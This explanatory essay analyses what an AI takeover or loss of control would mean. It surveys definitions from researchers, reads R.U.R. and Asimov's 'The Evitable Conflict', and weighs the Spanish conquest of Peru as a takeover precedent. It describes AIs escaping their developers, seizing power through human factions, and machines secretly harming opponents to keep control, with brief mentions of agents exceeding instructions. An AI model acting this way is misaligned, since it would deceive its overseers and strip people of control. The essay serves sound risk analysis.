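# Must an AI takeover defeat humanity decisively, and what would an AI victory look like?

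## What it could mean for humans to lose to AI

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control of human affairs against human wishes. Most writers trace the danger to misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with what its developers intended. Many also picture a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, though some think a very large number of systems no smarter than people would be enough for a takeover.

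The literature mostly deals with how likely a takeover is and how to prevent it, and less with what would count as one. Authors often use the word for quite different events: the killing of everyone, the capture of armies and governments, a settlement that people accept under pressure, or a slow loss of human influence without a machine revolt. These events differ in how many people die, whether anyone could reverse them, and how powerful the AI would need to be. If one forecaster puts the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent and another at 50, they may disagree about AI or only about what "takeover" means.

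### Whose defeat

In the phrase "humans lose to the AI they created", "humans" could mean the company that trains the system, the state that has authority over the company, or the whole species, which lives with the consequences. Any of these can lose without the others losing. Suppose an AI copies itself out of its developer's data centre, and the police find and shut down every copy within a week. The company would have lost control of its product, but the state and the species would have lost very little.

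People could also lose power without any AI rebelling. The research group Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to seize a state. The AI may do exactly what its operators tell it, so citizens and their institutions lose while the AI's makers may win. In *Could a company overpower nations* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, because people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. A government that has to buy its protection from a company is in a weak position to regulate it.

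*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a farmer who cannot cook has control over growing food but not over making dinner, and so goes hungry after a good harvest. On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when a faulty AI wrecks a country's food distribution and the country can no longer feed itself reliably.

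That is a useful correction to the habit of treating control as a single object that passes from one side to the other, but it is also very broad. Chin and colleagues say that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time, and their examples include a truck driver whose brakes fail. So losing control of something doesn't by itself mean that humanity has been beaten. That depends on the level of the loss, and in particular on whether people can still change their goals and try again after a failure.

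### Two definitions of winning

Holden Karnofsky gave the bluntest account of defeat in a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He meant a literal, physical defeat in which everyone could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", rather than one in which AIs subtly manipulate people or leave them less informed.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover in terms of power. He wanted a definition precise enough to base a forecast on. The AIs must go egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans may control them, which excludes a coup by a few people using obedient AIs. The AIs must seize effectively all power held by civilisations that began on Earth, and they must not have acquired it through payment or trade with humans in deals that the AIs largely honour. Greenblatt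 also excludes futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as computer emulations of particular people's brains, hold an appreciable share of the power. The definition doesn't require any deaths, but he separately guesses that about half of the people now living would die in a takeover.

An invented case shows how far apart the two accounts are. Imagine that AI systems run the world's power grids, payment networks and weapons, and that one night they stop taking orders. Nobody dies. Food still arrives, people keep their homes, travel where they like, and go on electing parliaments whose laws the machines ignore. On Greenblatt's definition this is a takeover, because AIs that nobody controls have seized effectively all power and paid nothing for it. On Karnofsky's account it is not a defeat, because the AIs have killed, enslaved and contained no one. (One could read his "could" more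 loosely, so that people are defeated as soon as the AIs are able to do these things to them. Then the quiet night qualifies, but so does any earlier evening on which the AIs had the ability and left it unused.)

AIs could also reach the same outcome by spending thirty years buying the grids and networks, paying what they promised and keeping to the terms. Power would end up in exactly the same hands, but by Greenblatt's definition this would not be a takeover. There is good reason to exclude it, since people who sell get something in return and could have refused. But "largely honoured" is a matter of degree, and the sellers' grandchildren would inherit a world without human power, which they never agreed to. Some writers therefore call it a takeover whenever AIs end up with most of the power, whether or not they got it lawfully.

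### Decisive and major strategic advantage

Both accounts describe an outcome, while a further pair of terms describes the strength an AI would need. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An AI could hold such an advantage for years without using it.

Joe Carlsmith quotes the definition in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025) and explains why so much of the classic argument starts from it. An AI considering going rogue would ordinarily weigh how likely it is to fail, how bad failure would be, what it would have to do along the way, and how satisfactory its situation is if it behaves. Most of these considerations stop mattering if the AI can take the world very easily by many different routes, which Carlsmith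 notes is slightly more than Bostrom's definition requires. Failure is then no longer a serious worry, and if the AI is averse to lying or violence, it can probably find a route that doesn't involve them. Its choice depends only on whether it would rather have the world than not, so even a weak preference for having it is enough.

Carlsmith regards the single all-powerful AI as an extreme version of what he calls global vulnerability conditions. Under these conditions, people keep their power only because AIs don't choose to take it, or because active efforts to restrict the AIs' options happen to succeed. He thinks humanity may well be able to avoid the extreme version, but the broader condition looks much harder to avoid if AI development continues without slowing.

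In the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala objected that world domination is too high a threshold. If an AI launched an attack meant to destroy human civilisation, and the attack killed much of humanity but also destroyed the AI, Bostrom's term would not apply because nobody would dominate the world afterwards. Yet it would be absurd to say that no catastrophe had occurred. Sotala therefore introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defined a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. He also gave reasons why an AI might act before it was strong enough to win.

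The two terms measure different things. Ten million people is roughly one in eight hundred people now alive, so a major strategic advantage covers everything from a disaster on the scale of a large war, which governments survive, to the death of nearly everyone. Humans could also lose without any AI winning, as with Sotala's attacker. Greenblatt's definition does not count the mutual destruction as a takeover, however many people it kills.

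### Domination, incapacitation, disenfranchisement

The claim that people have lost power goes further than the claim that an AI has won, but most arguments move from one to the other without comment. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines this step. Adam Bales, a philosopher who wrote the paper at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek power, will get a great deal of it, and won't care about human flourishing. He then considers what would follow for people.

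He distinguishes three losses. Domination is illegitimate power over what people do. An employer dominates a migrant worker if he locks away her passport so that she has to accept whatever shifts he gives her. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains isn't dominating the players, because they consent and the training is for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life. If a factory upstream drains the river that a village farms with, the villagers can no longer live as they did, even though nobody orders them about. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. A smaller-scale example is a comfortable territory whose residents have no vote in the parliament that makes their laws.

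On one view, which Bales takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, someone dominates you if they could control you, whether or not they ever do, so even a kind master dominates you. Bales thinks that AI systems in charge of armies and economies would fairly clearly dominate people in this sense, so he focuses on power that the AIs actually use.

Bales shows that one party's gain in power is not always another's loss, as the quickest argument for human disempowerment assumes. Power over others does work that way, since nobody can dominate without somebody being dominated. But one party can gain power to do things without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too. The usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect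 them to seek power to do things. The quick argument then treats this as if it were power over others.

Two better arguments replace it. In one, AIs acquire power over people because they want human labour or want to stop people from interfering. Bales says this argument depends on two conditions. First, the AIs have to fall in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, because weak systems can't control people, and very strong ones have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. Second, force has to serve the AIs better than trade. Nations often buy the products of each other's labour because war harms even the victor, and an AI that attacked people would face retaliation from humans and any AIs still on their side.

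The other argument, which is about resources, needs neither condition. If an AI takes nearly everything that people need, they lose the means to live well, even if it never gives them orders, doesn't claim to be their master and has no use for them. This argument does require the AI to have a goal that takes vast resources. Bales compares two stock-trading systems. One has the goal of advising on a single trade within the next minute, which takes few resources. The other has the goal of making money, where more is always better and nothing limits when or how. Bales calls this a broadly-scoped goal, and a system that has one and is strong enough to seize basically all resources has a reason to do so.

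By the end of the paper, Bales has collected ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment:

- On goals: some AI systems will pursue goals; some of those goals will be broad in scope; people will lack the control needed to make the goals compatible with human flourishing; and the goals will make power worth seeking.
- On strength: some of these systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks; they will outnumber people; and people will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
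- On circumstances: the Goldilocks zone exists; force works better than peaceful cooperation; and AIs will seek their power in settings where their gain disempowers others.

Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment. The case for expecting disempowerment is fairly strong if the assumptions of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, are right. But Bales finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and leaves the matter unsettled.

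Bales is explicit that radical disempowerment could result without all ten of his claims being true. The resource argument, for example, works without a Goldilocks zone or a comparison between force and trade. It would therefore be a mistake to judge the case by multiplying the claims' probabilities, which would give about 11 per cent if the claims were independent and each 80 per cent likely. But this also counts against his own summary, which says that extremely powerful AIs are required. Showing that the case is strongest when the AIs are extremely powerful does not show that less powerful AIs would be insufficient.

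Bales's footnotes contain some of the counterexamples. Many systems with modest goals, each using a little power over people, might together incapacitate them. Many systems that each take a small quantity of resources might together strip the world of them. Or a coalition of modest systems might find that seizing power jointly is the easiest way for each to get what it wants. Bales sets these cases aside, mostly because interactions among many systems would need a paper of their own, which is reasonable given his subject. He also leaves out the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to understand or shape. This is close to what others call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, and it doesn't require especially powerful AI.

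Karnofsky questions a different assumption, that the AIs must be radically more capable than people. He considers systems that can do only roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, and assuming the first such system arrives around 2036, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, even before the copies earn money to rent more machines. He argues that they could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it, even without being geniuses.

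This reduces how capable each AI has to be, but hardly changes how powerful the group has to be, since a population that can overpower every government on Earth is extremely empowered, however ordinary its members. Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs coordinate and aim to overthrow humanity, which is much of what Bales finds speculative. So Bales's conclusion holds up reasonably well for a takeover in the narrow sense, where AIs seize control against resistance and must together be very strong. It does not hold for disempowerment in general, because people could lose their say over the future without any AI, or alliance of AIs, ever being strong enough to beat them in a fight.

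The word "radical" is also somewhat vague. Bales imagines a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and lives well, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People are disenfranchised on a colossal scale because they have no say in nearly everything that happens, but a person alive at the time might not notice. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this is disempowerment, since he finds it hard to separate that question from whether the outcome is bad.

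### Degrees of loss of control

Governments have mostly adopted the phrase "loss of control" instead, and their definitions differ on whether the loss has to be final. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A coding assistant that wipes a database against instructions arguably meets the EU's definition but clearly doesn't meet the report's.

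*The Loss of Control Playbook*, published in November 2025 by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, tries to sort loss of control by degree. Apollo studies whether AI models deceive and evade tests. The team reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to put a price on. They rated each scenario's severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. They used these ratings to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

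| Degree | Boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below about $1.4 billion in damage, a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation | A shopping agent buys something without asking its user |
| Bounded loss of control | Above that threshold; people can contain the harm, perhaps at great cost | An AI escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing |
| Strict loss of control | Existential catastrophe; no later action allows recovery | Human extinction |

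Eight of the twelve scenarios were bounded, and the other four were strict and ended in extinction. None was a deviation, which is why Stix and colleagues argue that officials should not call every misbehaving chatbot a loss of control. They warn that none of the boundaries between these categories is exact. The exercise does show that when authors describe specific ways of losing control of AI, they mostly describe disasters that people survive and eventually contain.

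It is a poor guide to quieter defeats, though, for two methodological reasons. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because its nature is too uncertain for their approach. They also used one estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so the two always rise together on their graph, which has no place for a permanent outcome that does little economic damage. In the invented case of the machines that stop taking orders one night, the factories keep running, so the economic damage might be close to zero even though the loss might be permanent.

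### Four questions to put to each case

"Takeover" and "loss of control" each cover different kinds of events, so it helps to break an AI victory into parts, one of which is who lost which power. A company can lose control of a model, a state can lose control of its army, a population can lose its livelihood, and humanity can lose its say in the future. Showing that one of these losses happens in a scenario doesn't show that the others do.

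Another question is whether force decided the outcome. If it did, the AIs had to be strong enough to win a fight, and people presumably knew they were in one. If people sold their position, or handed it over because AIs did the job better, military strength may be a very poor predictor of who ends up in charge.

It also matters whether the loss can be reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of restoring it. People could meet both conditions even if they were numerous and prosperous. A society that depends on AI for almost everything can meet neither, as long as its institutions can still challenge what the AIs do and revise the arrangements they operate under.

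Lastly, the outcome for humans depends on what the AI still needs from them. Bales notes that if humans provide nothing of value to an AI, it has one less reason to avoid harming them. An AI that can't run its power stations and chip factories without human workers has to keep some of them alive and willing, or at least obedient. Those workers can use this need to bargain, even after their governments have fallen. They lose that leverage if the AI learns to do the work itself, and it can then impose new terms, even years after its victory.

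## Karel Čapek's R.U.R.: robots who win everything and cannot continue

In *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, robots kill every human except one and then find that they can't make more robots. The play introduced the word "robot", which comes from a word for forced labour. Čapek's robots look like people and are made in a factory from artificial living matter rather than metal, with vats for the livers and brains and a spinning mill for the nerves.

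The play exists in versions that differ on points that matter here. Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), in the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, has the whole plot but leaves out one of the two robot leaders. It also lacks some lines about the robots' dependence on people, which are in Čapek's Czech text of *R.U.R.*

### The cheapest worker

The inventor, old Rossum, wanted to build real people to prove that God was unnecessary. His successor, an engineer, wanted a workforce. Harry Domin, who manages the company, explains that the best worker is the cheapest one, so the engineer left out everything that doesn't contribute to work. In David Wyllie's fuller English translation of *R.U.R.* (2010), Domin says there is not much need for sexual organs if people are going to be made artificially. The robots are therefore sterile because the engineer simplified the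 product, and nobody intended it as a safety measure. The best robots last about twenty years, and the only way to replace them is a process the company keeps secret.

A robot costs 150 dollars and replaces two and a half workmen. Busman, the commercial manager, points out that any factory that doesn't buy robots will go out of business. Domin knows that this will put all the world's workers out of a job, but he expects it to end poverty and drudgery within ten years.

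### Humanity declines before the revolt

Over the next ten years, American workers riot and smash robots, people arm the robots against the rioters, and governments then buy robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, and Domin's wife Helena assumes that their commander ordered it. The same batch of papers reports another week without a birth.

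Dr Gall, the company's head of research, can't explain the missing births, except to say that people have become superfluous. Universities are petitioning for limits on robot production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more soldiers, and manufacturers keep ordering robots. Humanity is already dying out while the robots still obey, so defeating the revolt would not have been enough to save it.

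The revolt starts with Helena, who persuaded Gall to make a few hundred robots more human, hoping that they would then understand people and not hate them. One of them, Radius, refuses to work and tells her that he wants to be master over people. She saves him from the stamping mill, where the company destroys defective robots, and he later leads the attack on the factory. Robots set up an organisation at Le Havre and seize firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. In a leaflet, they order all robots to kill every human being, save the factories, mines and machinery, and then go back to work.

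The managers argue about what caused the revolt while they wait for the attack. Gall blames himself for changing the robots' temperament. Busman replies that only one robot in a million was altered, and that the real cause is the number of robots, which demand has driven up. Both explanations are probably needed, since Gall's changes led some robots to start a revolt that could succeed because there were so many of them.

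### A trump card that nobody could play

At first the managers are fairly calm, because robots can't make robots without old Rossum's manuscript. Domin had planned to take it away on a gunboat and expected to dictate terms within a month. But Helena, who didn't know about the plan, burned both copies that morning. She wanted to close the factory because children had stopped being born.

Before anyone discovers that the manuscript no longer exists, Busman proposes trading it to the robots in exchange for safe passage by ship for the people on the island. Without it, he points out, no robot will be alive in twenty years. He also wants to shell the factory once everyone is aboard, which Domin rejects as cheating. The managers agree to sell, and Domin goes to fetch the manuscript. Gall can't reconstruct it from memory and thinks that even with experiments it might take years.

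Busman then carries half a billion in cash out to the robots and dies when he touches a fence his colleagues have electrified. The money would probably have bought nothing anyway, since the manuscript was the only human possession the robots needed. Ten years earlier, another manager had laughed at the idea of paying robots wages, because there was nothing they wanted to buy.

The manuscript failed as a deterrent even before Helena burned it. Domin talks of what will happen once the robots find out that they can't make themselves, which suggests that nobody had told them, and a threat they didn't know about couldn't restrain them. Telling them earlier would also have been risky, since they might have stolen the manuscript and then killed the managers.

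### What the robots ask of Alquist

The robots storm the house and kill everyone except Alquist, the head of construction, who lays bricks himself. Radius spares him because he works with his hands, not to keep a human in reserve in case the robots need one. In Čapek's Czech text, Radius even declares that Alquist is a robot, and when Alquist shouts at the robots that they will perish without people, Radius answers that there are no people and orders the robots back to work.

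A year later the robots have mined a billion tons of coal and run nine million spindles day and night, and they have no room left to store what they have made. They thought they were producing it for future generations, but the machines that used to make robots now turn out only shapeless lumps. Eight million robots have died in that year, and within twenty years none will be left.

A committee of robots comes to Alquist for the formula. While they wait outside, he is alone in his laboratory, raging at them: "What, is a human of use to you now?" (from a recent translation, quoted in a review in Issues in Science and Technology). When they come in, they threaten him with death, and he tells them to kill him. They offer him the whole earth and ask him to name his conditions. In the Czech original, they also promise to put right everything they have done. He tells them to find other people,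 but they have already sent ships everywhere and found nobody.

The robots need Alquist's help, which seems to give him a very strong bargaining position, but he can't use it because he is a builder and never knew the formula. Radius finally demands that he experiment on living robots, and he can't bring himself to do it. According to the summary printed with the 1923 English version, the robots saved the wrong man and should have kept the company's physicist. If that means Gall, the judgement is reasonable, because he thought years of experiments might recover the process, and the robots had almost twenty years.

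### Total victory and its cost

The human defeat in *R.U.R.* is about as complete as a defeat can be. It meets both Karnofsky's test and Greenblatt's, and nobody is left who could reverse it. But it also dooms the robots, because they have killed everyone who might have restored the process for making more of them.

The robots depended on people for one piece of knowledge, which took up very little of anybody's working day. This dependence would have been easy to miss beforehand, because the robots already did the physical work and the office work, and production carried on without people. The share of the work that machines do is therefore a poor guide to whether they can manage alone. The answer also depends on the time span. A model that treats independence as a quantity would give the robots a high score in the first year after the killing and zero in the twentieth.

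In *The Phenomenology of Robots*, Kamila Kinyon (1999) offers a different explanation of why the victory fails, based on the philosopher Hegel. For Hegel, a master is someone recognised as master by another person. Killing the opponent defeats the purpose, since the dead can't recognise anybody. To win, the master would have to leave the loser alive and destroy only his independence. This fits Radius well, since he says he wants to be master over people and then helps exterminate them.

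The need for recognition fits the committee less well, since the robots don't ask Alquist to acknowledge their rule, only to tell them how to make more robots. That need also depends on a particular psychology, which an AI may or may not have, whereas any system that wears out needs some way to replace its parts. The play's problem of reproduction is therefore more useful for thinking about AI.

### What the ending changes

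The play ends with two of Gall's robots, Primus and a female robot named Helena. Alquist tests them by threatening to dissect one, and each offers to die in the other's place. He sends them away and calls them Adam and Eve.

The ending offers some hope for life but none for the people who have died. According to the summary in the English version, mankind is about to start afresh. In the Czech, Alquist reads from Genesis and then says in a long speech that life will not perish and that "only we have perished". He expects the houses and machines to fall apart, and he doesn't think the new couple will have any use for human art or ideas. On this account, the robots' order also disappears, and the world passes to descendants who don't closely resemble either humans or robots.

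Kinyon takes the speech as a claim that man will rule the universe again, but the words about ruling come from the Genesis passage, and Alquist's own words suggest the opposite. Kinyon also reports that Čapek was unsure about the implications of his ending. The play never explains how Primus and Helena could have children. The committee has just told Alquist that robots are sterile, and Gall claimed to have changed only a few details of their bodies, mainly their irritability. The robots will therefore die out when expected unless something close to a miracle happens.

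### Asimov's Machines: control without a revolt

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four computers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions, with no revolt and no human defeat. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, learns that the Machines have begun to make small errors, which should not happen. He questions the four regional Vice Co-ordinators and notices that the errors have harmed several people and companies connected with the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines. He concludes that the Society's members are disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit the Machines and return power to humans, and he proposes to suppress the Society.

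Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells Byerley that this won't work because the errors are deliberate. Asimov's robots obey a First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Calvin argues that the Machines have extended this law from individuals to humanity. In her view, they believe that humanity needs them, so they do a little harm to selected opponents to stay in charge, and they keep this secret because people would be angry and resist. This is only her inference, but it explains the pattern better than Byerley's theory, since saboteurs would be unlikely to choose errors that hurt themselves.

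The story leaves open whether this is a loss. Byerley is horrified that humanity no longer has a say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never really had one, because people were always at the mercy of economic and natural forces. She says the Machines can now manage those forces and end war.

Calvin's reply is weaker than it looks. Like a drought, the Machines limit what people can do, but they also secretly do something like singling out their opponents and ruining their careers. In Bales's terms, this is arguably domination, though mild and well-meant, as well as disenfranchisement. Whether it is also bad for people depends entirely on whether the Machines are right about what harms humanity, and nobody in the story can correct them if they are wrong.

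Asimov's Machines also have a different reason for keeping people alive. Čapek's robots needed humans to make more robots, but didn't realise it. The Machines might be able to run the economy without human help, but their purpose is to look after humanity. That purpose could last as long as the Machines do, whereas a practical need for people ends once machines learn to do the work themselves.

### Long wars and hateful machines

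Some researchers complain that fiction about AI favours a long war against machines that hate people. They expect a real takeover attempt to succeed or fail quickly, and any harm to people to be a by-product of unrelated aims. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger to engineers who have nothing against ants but flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric project. Bostrom has described a "good story bias" towards scenarios that make a good plot.

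Only half of this applies to *R.U.R.* The war is short. The island falls about a week after news of the robots' organisation arrives, and a year later Alquist is the only human left on earth. But the robots do hate people, and the plot depends on it, because indifferent robots would have had little reason to kill Gall before he could do his job.

Even without their hatred, the robots would still need people. A capable and indifferent AI would probably check what it still needed from humans before it harmed them, and spare the workers it couldn't yet replace, so it would be much less likely to make Radius's mistake. This check would matter more if the AI won within days, because it might have had little time to learn those workers' jobs.

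Asimov's story has no war or malice. Its doubtful assumption is instead that a built-in law would keep the Machines devoted to human welfare. How they gain control doesn't depend on that law. Officials follow the Machines' advice because it is usually good. They can't tell a deliberate error from an accidental one, and they suspect each other when something goes wrong. Machines with quite different aims could steer people the same way as long as their advice was worth taking.

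## The Spanish conquest of Peru: ruling an empire before it is defeated

In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro's 168 Spanish soldiers captured Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca Empire, and began giving orders through him. Spain took another forty years to defeat the last independent Inca state. Some writers on AI risk treat the conquest as a precedent, because Pizarro gained control of perhaps 12 to 16 million people whose armies he almost certainly couldn't have beaten in an open war.

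The comparison comes mainly from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He warned that he was not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

### A small force with modest advantages

Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, describes the view he was arguing against. An AI starts out in some laboratory with very little money or equipment. To take over, it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, and for that it would need godlike intelligence or technology. Anyone who doubts that AI will have such powers can then dismiss the danger. His argument against this view has five steps:

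1. In the early 1500s, three commanders with tiny forces took over large territories within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and held the Aztec capital by 1521. Pizarro did much the same in Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had by 1513 seized the ports that Portugal wanted around the Indian Ocean.
2. Luck and individual genius are poor explanations, since all three men came from one corner of Europe within a generation.
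3. Better technology explains only part of their success. Steel armour, horses and guns were new to the Americas, but the men who had them still died in battle, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. If Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his equipment and then gone home, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico.
4. The rest of the explanation is probably skill in strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors had this skill because they, or people they could learn from, had done this sort of thing before.
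5. An AI could get a similar edge from intelligence instead of experience. It might then take over with few resources, little initial knowledge of the world, and technology only somewhat better than its rivals'.

Kokotajlo concludes only that takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people sometimes think. He adds that his conclusion is even stronger if the conquerors had no special cunning, presumably because they won with less. But that holds only if nothing else, such as an epidemic or a civil war, made up for the lack of cunning. Otherwise, the cases are weaker evidence about an AI without such help.

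### An emperor as hostage

The Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir died around 1528, probably of smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought over the throne. Huáscar held the capital, Cusco, while Atahualpa had the main army in the north. Atahualpa's generals had just won the war and captured Huáscar when Pizarro reached the highland town of Cajamarca on 15 November 1532.

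Atahualpa was staying just outside the town, with an army close by. Scouts had told him that the Spaniards were killing and enslaving people on the coast, and according to one early chronicle an envoy advised him to burn them in their sleeping quarters. He still came to meet Pizarro the next day, with about 6,000 followers, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards (106 on foot and 62 on horseback) ambushed them in the square, killed at least 2,000 and seized the emperor. His army backed away, perhaps because attacking would have endangered his life.

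Pizarro needed Atahualpa alive. Under threat of death, Atahualpa told his generals to hold back, and he promised a room full of gold and twice as much silver for his freedom. The treasure arrived between December and May. But Pizarro didn't control everything his prisoner did. Atahualpa had Huáscar killed, removing a rival whom the Spaniards might have put on the throne.

In mid-1533 the Spaniards executed Atahualpa over rumours that he was planning a secret attack. An officer who had gone to look for the hidden army came back and reported no sign of one. The execution was also risky, because Atahualpa's northern generals no longer had a hostage to worry about and went on fighting. Pizarro crowned one of Atahualpa's brothers, who soon died, and then another, Manco Inca. Bauer and colleagues write in *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire* that Manco at first helped the Spaniards occupy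 Cusco. They entered the city on 15 November 1533, a day short of a year after the ambush.

Most of the people who fought on the Spanish side were Andean. The Huanca wanted revenge for their long subjection to the Inca. The Cañari had suffered terribly under Atahualpa during the civil war, and the Chachapoya hoped for independence. By one estimate, Spain had about 3,000 of its own soldiers and 150,000 Indigenous allies in Peru by 1535.

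All this fits Kokotajlo's model of conquest. In his talk, he called military takeover a "diplomatic process" of getting people to obey. A conqueror presents himself as the leader everyone expects everyone else to follow, defeats rival claimants one at a time, and uses the allies he gains from each victory in the next fight. In this model, he never has to be stronger than all his opponents together, so he doesn't need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. For the AI version, Kokotajlo imagines that a human faction with AI advisers defeats the other humans, and then the advisers turn out to be the real rulers.

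### The revolt and the state at Vilcabamba

Pizarro left two of his brothers in charge of Cusco, and they mistreated Manco so badly that he ended his alliance with Spain and decided to rebel. He got out of the city by offering to fetch a golden statue. In May 1536 he returned with an army and besieged Cusco for ten months. His forces wiped out four relief columns sent from Lima, and one of his generals attacked Lima itself.

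The siege failed partly because many of the empire's subject peoples didn't join it. Near Lima, archaeologists have found the remains of about 70 people who probably died in the uprising. European weapons killed some of them, but local weapons killed the great majority, which suggests that Andeans did much of the fighting against the revolt.

Manco withdrew, beat the Spaniards in an open battle, and in 1537 set up a smaller Inca state in the mountains at Vilcabamba. Meanwhile, the Spaniards were fighting each other. Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's former partner, seized Cusco in 1537, and one of Pizarro's brothers executed him the next year. Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541 and Manco in 1544.

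Dean and Perez Trujillo (2015), in *The Archaeology of Rebellion and Resistance*, describe Vilcabamba as the seat of Inca resistance until 1572 and note that the few surviving accounts of the early years mostly take the Spanish point of view. For much of that time Spain preferred negotiation to war, and a treaty of 1566 made Vilcabamba a Spanish vassal, at least formally. Then the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, ordered an invasion. His troops captured Manco's son Túpac Amaru, the last Inca ruler, and Toledo had him executed in Cusco.

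### When had the Inca lost?

Capturing Atahualpa gave Pizarro a veto over the Inca state and a way to extract its gold, but his hold depended on keeping Atahualpa alive. The capture was less decisive than it looks in hindsight, because Atahualpa's best generals were still free, with most of his troops. If they had been willing to sacrifice their emperor, they could probably have destroyed the Spaniards within weeks.

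By the time they held Cusco a year later, the Spaniards were choosing the emperor themselves. This gave them firmer control, because they could replace a ruler who died. But they still relied on Manco's cooperation, which he could withdraw. In 1536 he had an army, a legitimate claim to the throne, and enemies who were about to fight a civil war among themselves.

The end of the siege in March 1537 is therefore a better date for the loss, because by then the Inca had tried to reverse the conquest under fairly good conditions and had failed. The Spaniards then recognised another of Huayna Capac's sons, Paullu, as emperor in Manco's place, so they no longer depended on any one collaborator. But nobody at the time could have been sure that the conquest would last, and a longer war among the Spaniards might have given the Inca another chance to reverse it.

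The fall of Vilcabamba in 1572 ended the last Inca government but hardly changed who ruled Peru. Spaniards had controlled Cusco for almost four decades by then, while an independent Inca ruler was alive and sometimes at war with them. *Inca Apocalypse* (2020), by the archaeologist R. Alan Covey, treats the conquest as an uneven process and not simply as a decisive victory at Cajamarca. Waiting for a final defeat would have meant recognizing the Inca's loss of control about 35 years late.

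These dates are for the Inca rulers, and their subjects may have seen things differently. Mumford (2022), in a review of *Inca Apocalypse*, explains that recent historians have found that Indigenous people didn't always see the change from Inca to Spanish rulers as a turning point. Covey, who wrote the book, thinks many Andeans did, if not at once then within a few decades. The Huanca or the Cañari may have seen 1533 as a liberation. Their loss came later and more gradually, as Toledo moved Indigenous people into Spanish-style towns and expanded forced labour in the mines. In Mexico, too, the Spaniards broke their treaties with the allies who had helped them win. People who used an AI to defeat their rivals could end up in the same position, and they might not notice when they lost because they would still be defeating those rivals.

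### Epidemics, steel and a king overseas

The main objection to Kokotajlo's essay, made by Matthew Barnett in an online reply, is that smallpox and other Old World diseases destroyed these societies, and that strategy and weapons had relatively little to do with it. Barnett argued that a country that loses most of its people and then falls into civil war has more or less stopped functioning, so we can learn little about healthy societies from its conquest.

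Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He argued that even a 90 per cent fall in population would have left the Aztecs and Inca vastly outnumbering the invaders. On his reasoning, if a small force can normally take over a society 10,000 times its size, it can take over one 1,000 times its size without help from an epidemic. Barnett answered that Afonso had taken trading ports, not whole civilisations. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but dropped that limit after reading several long histories.

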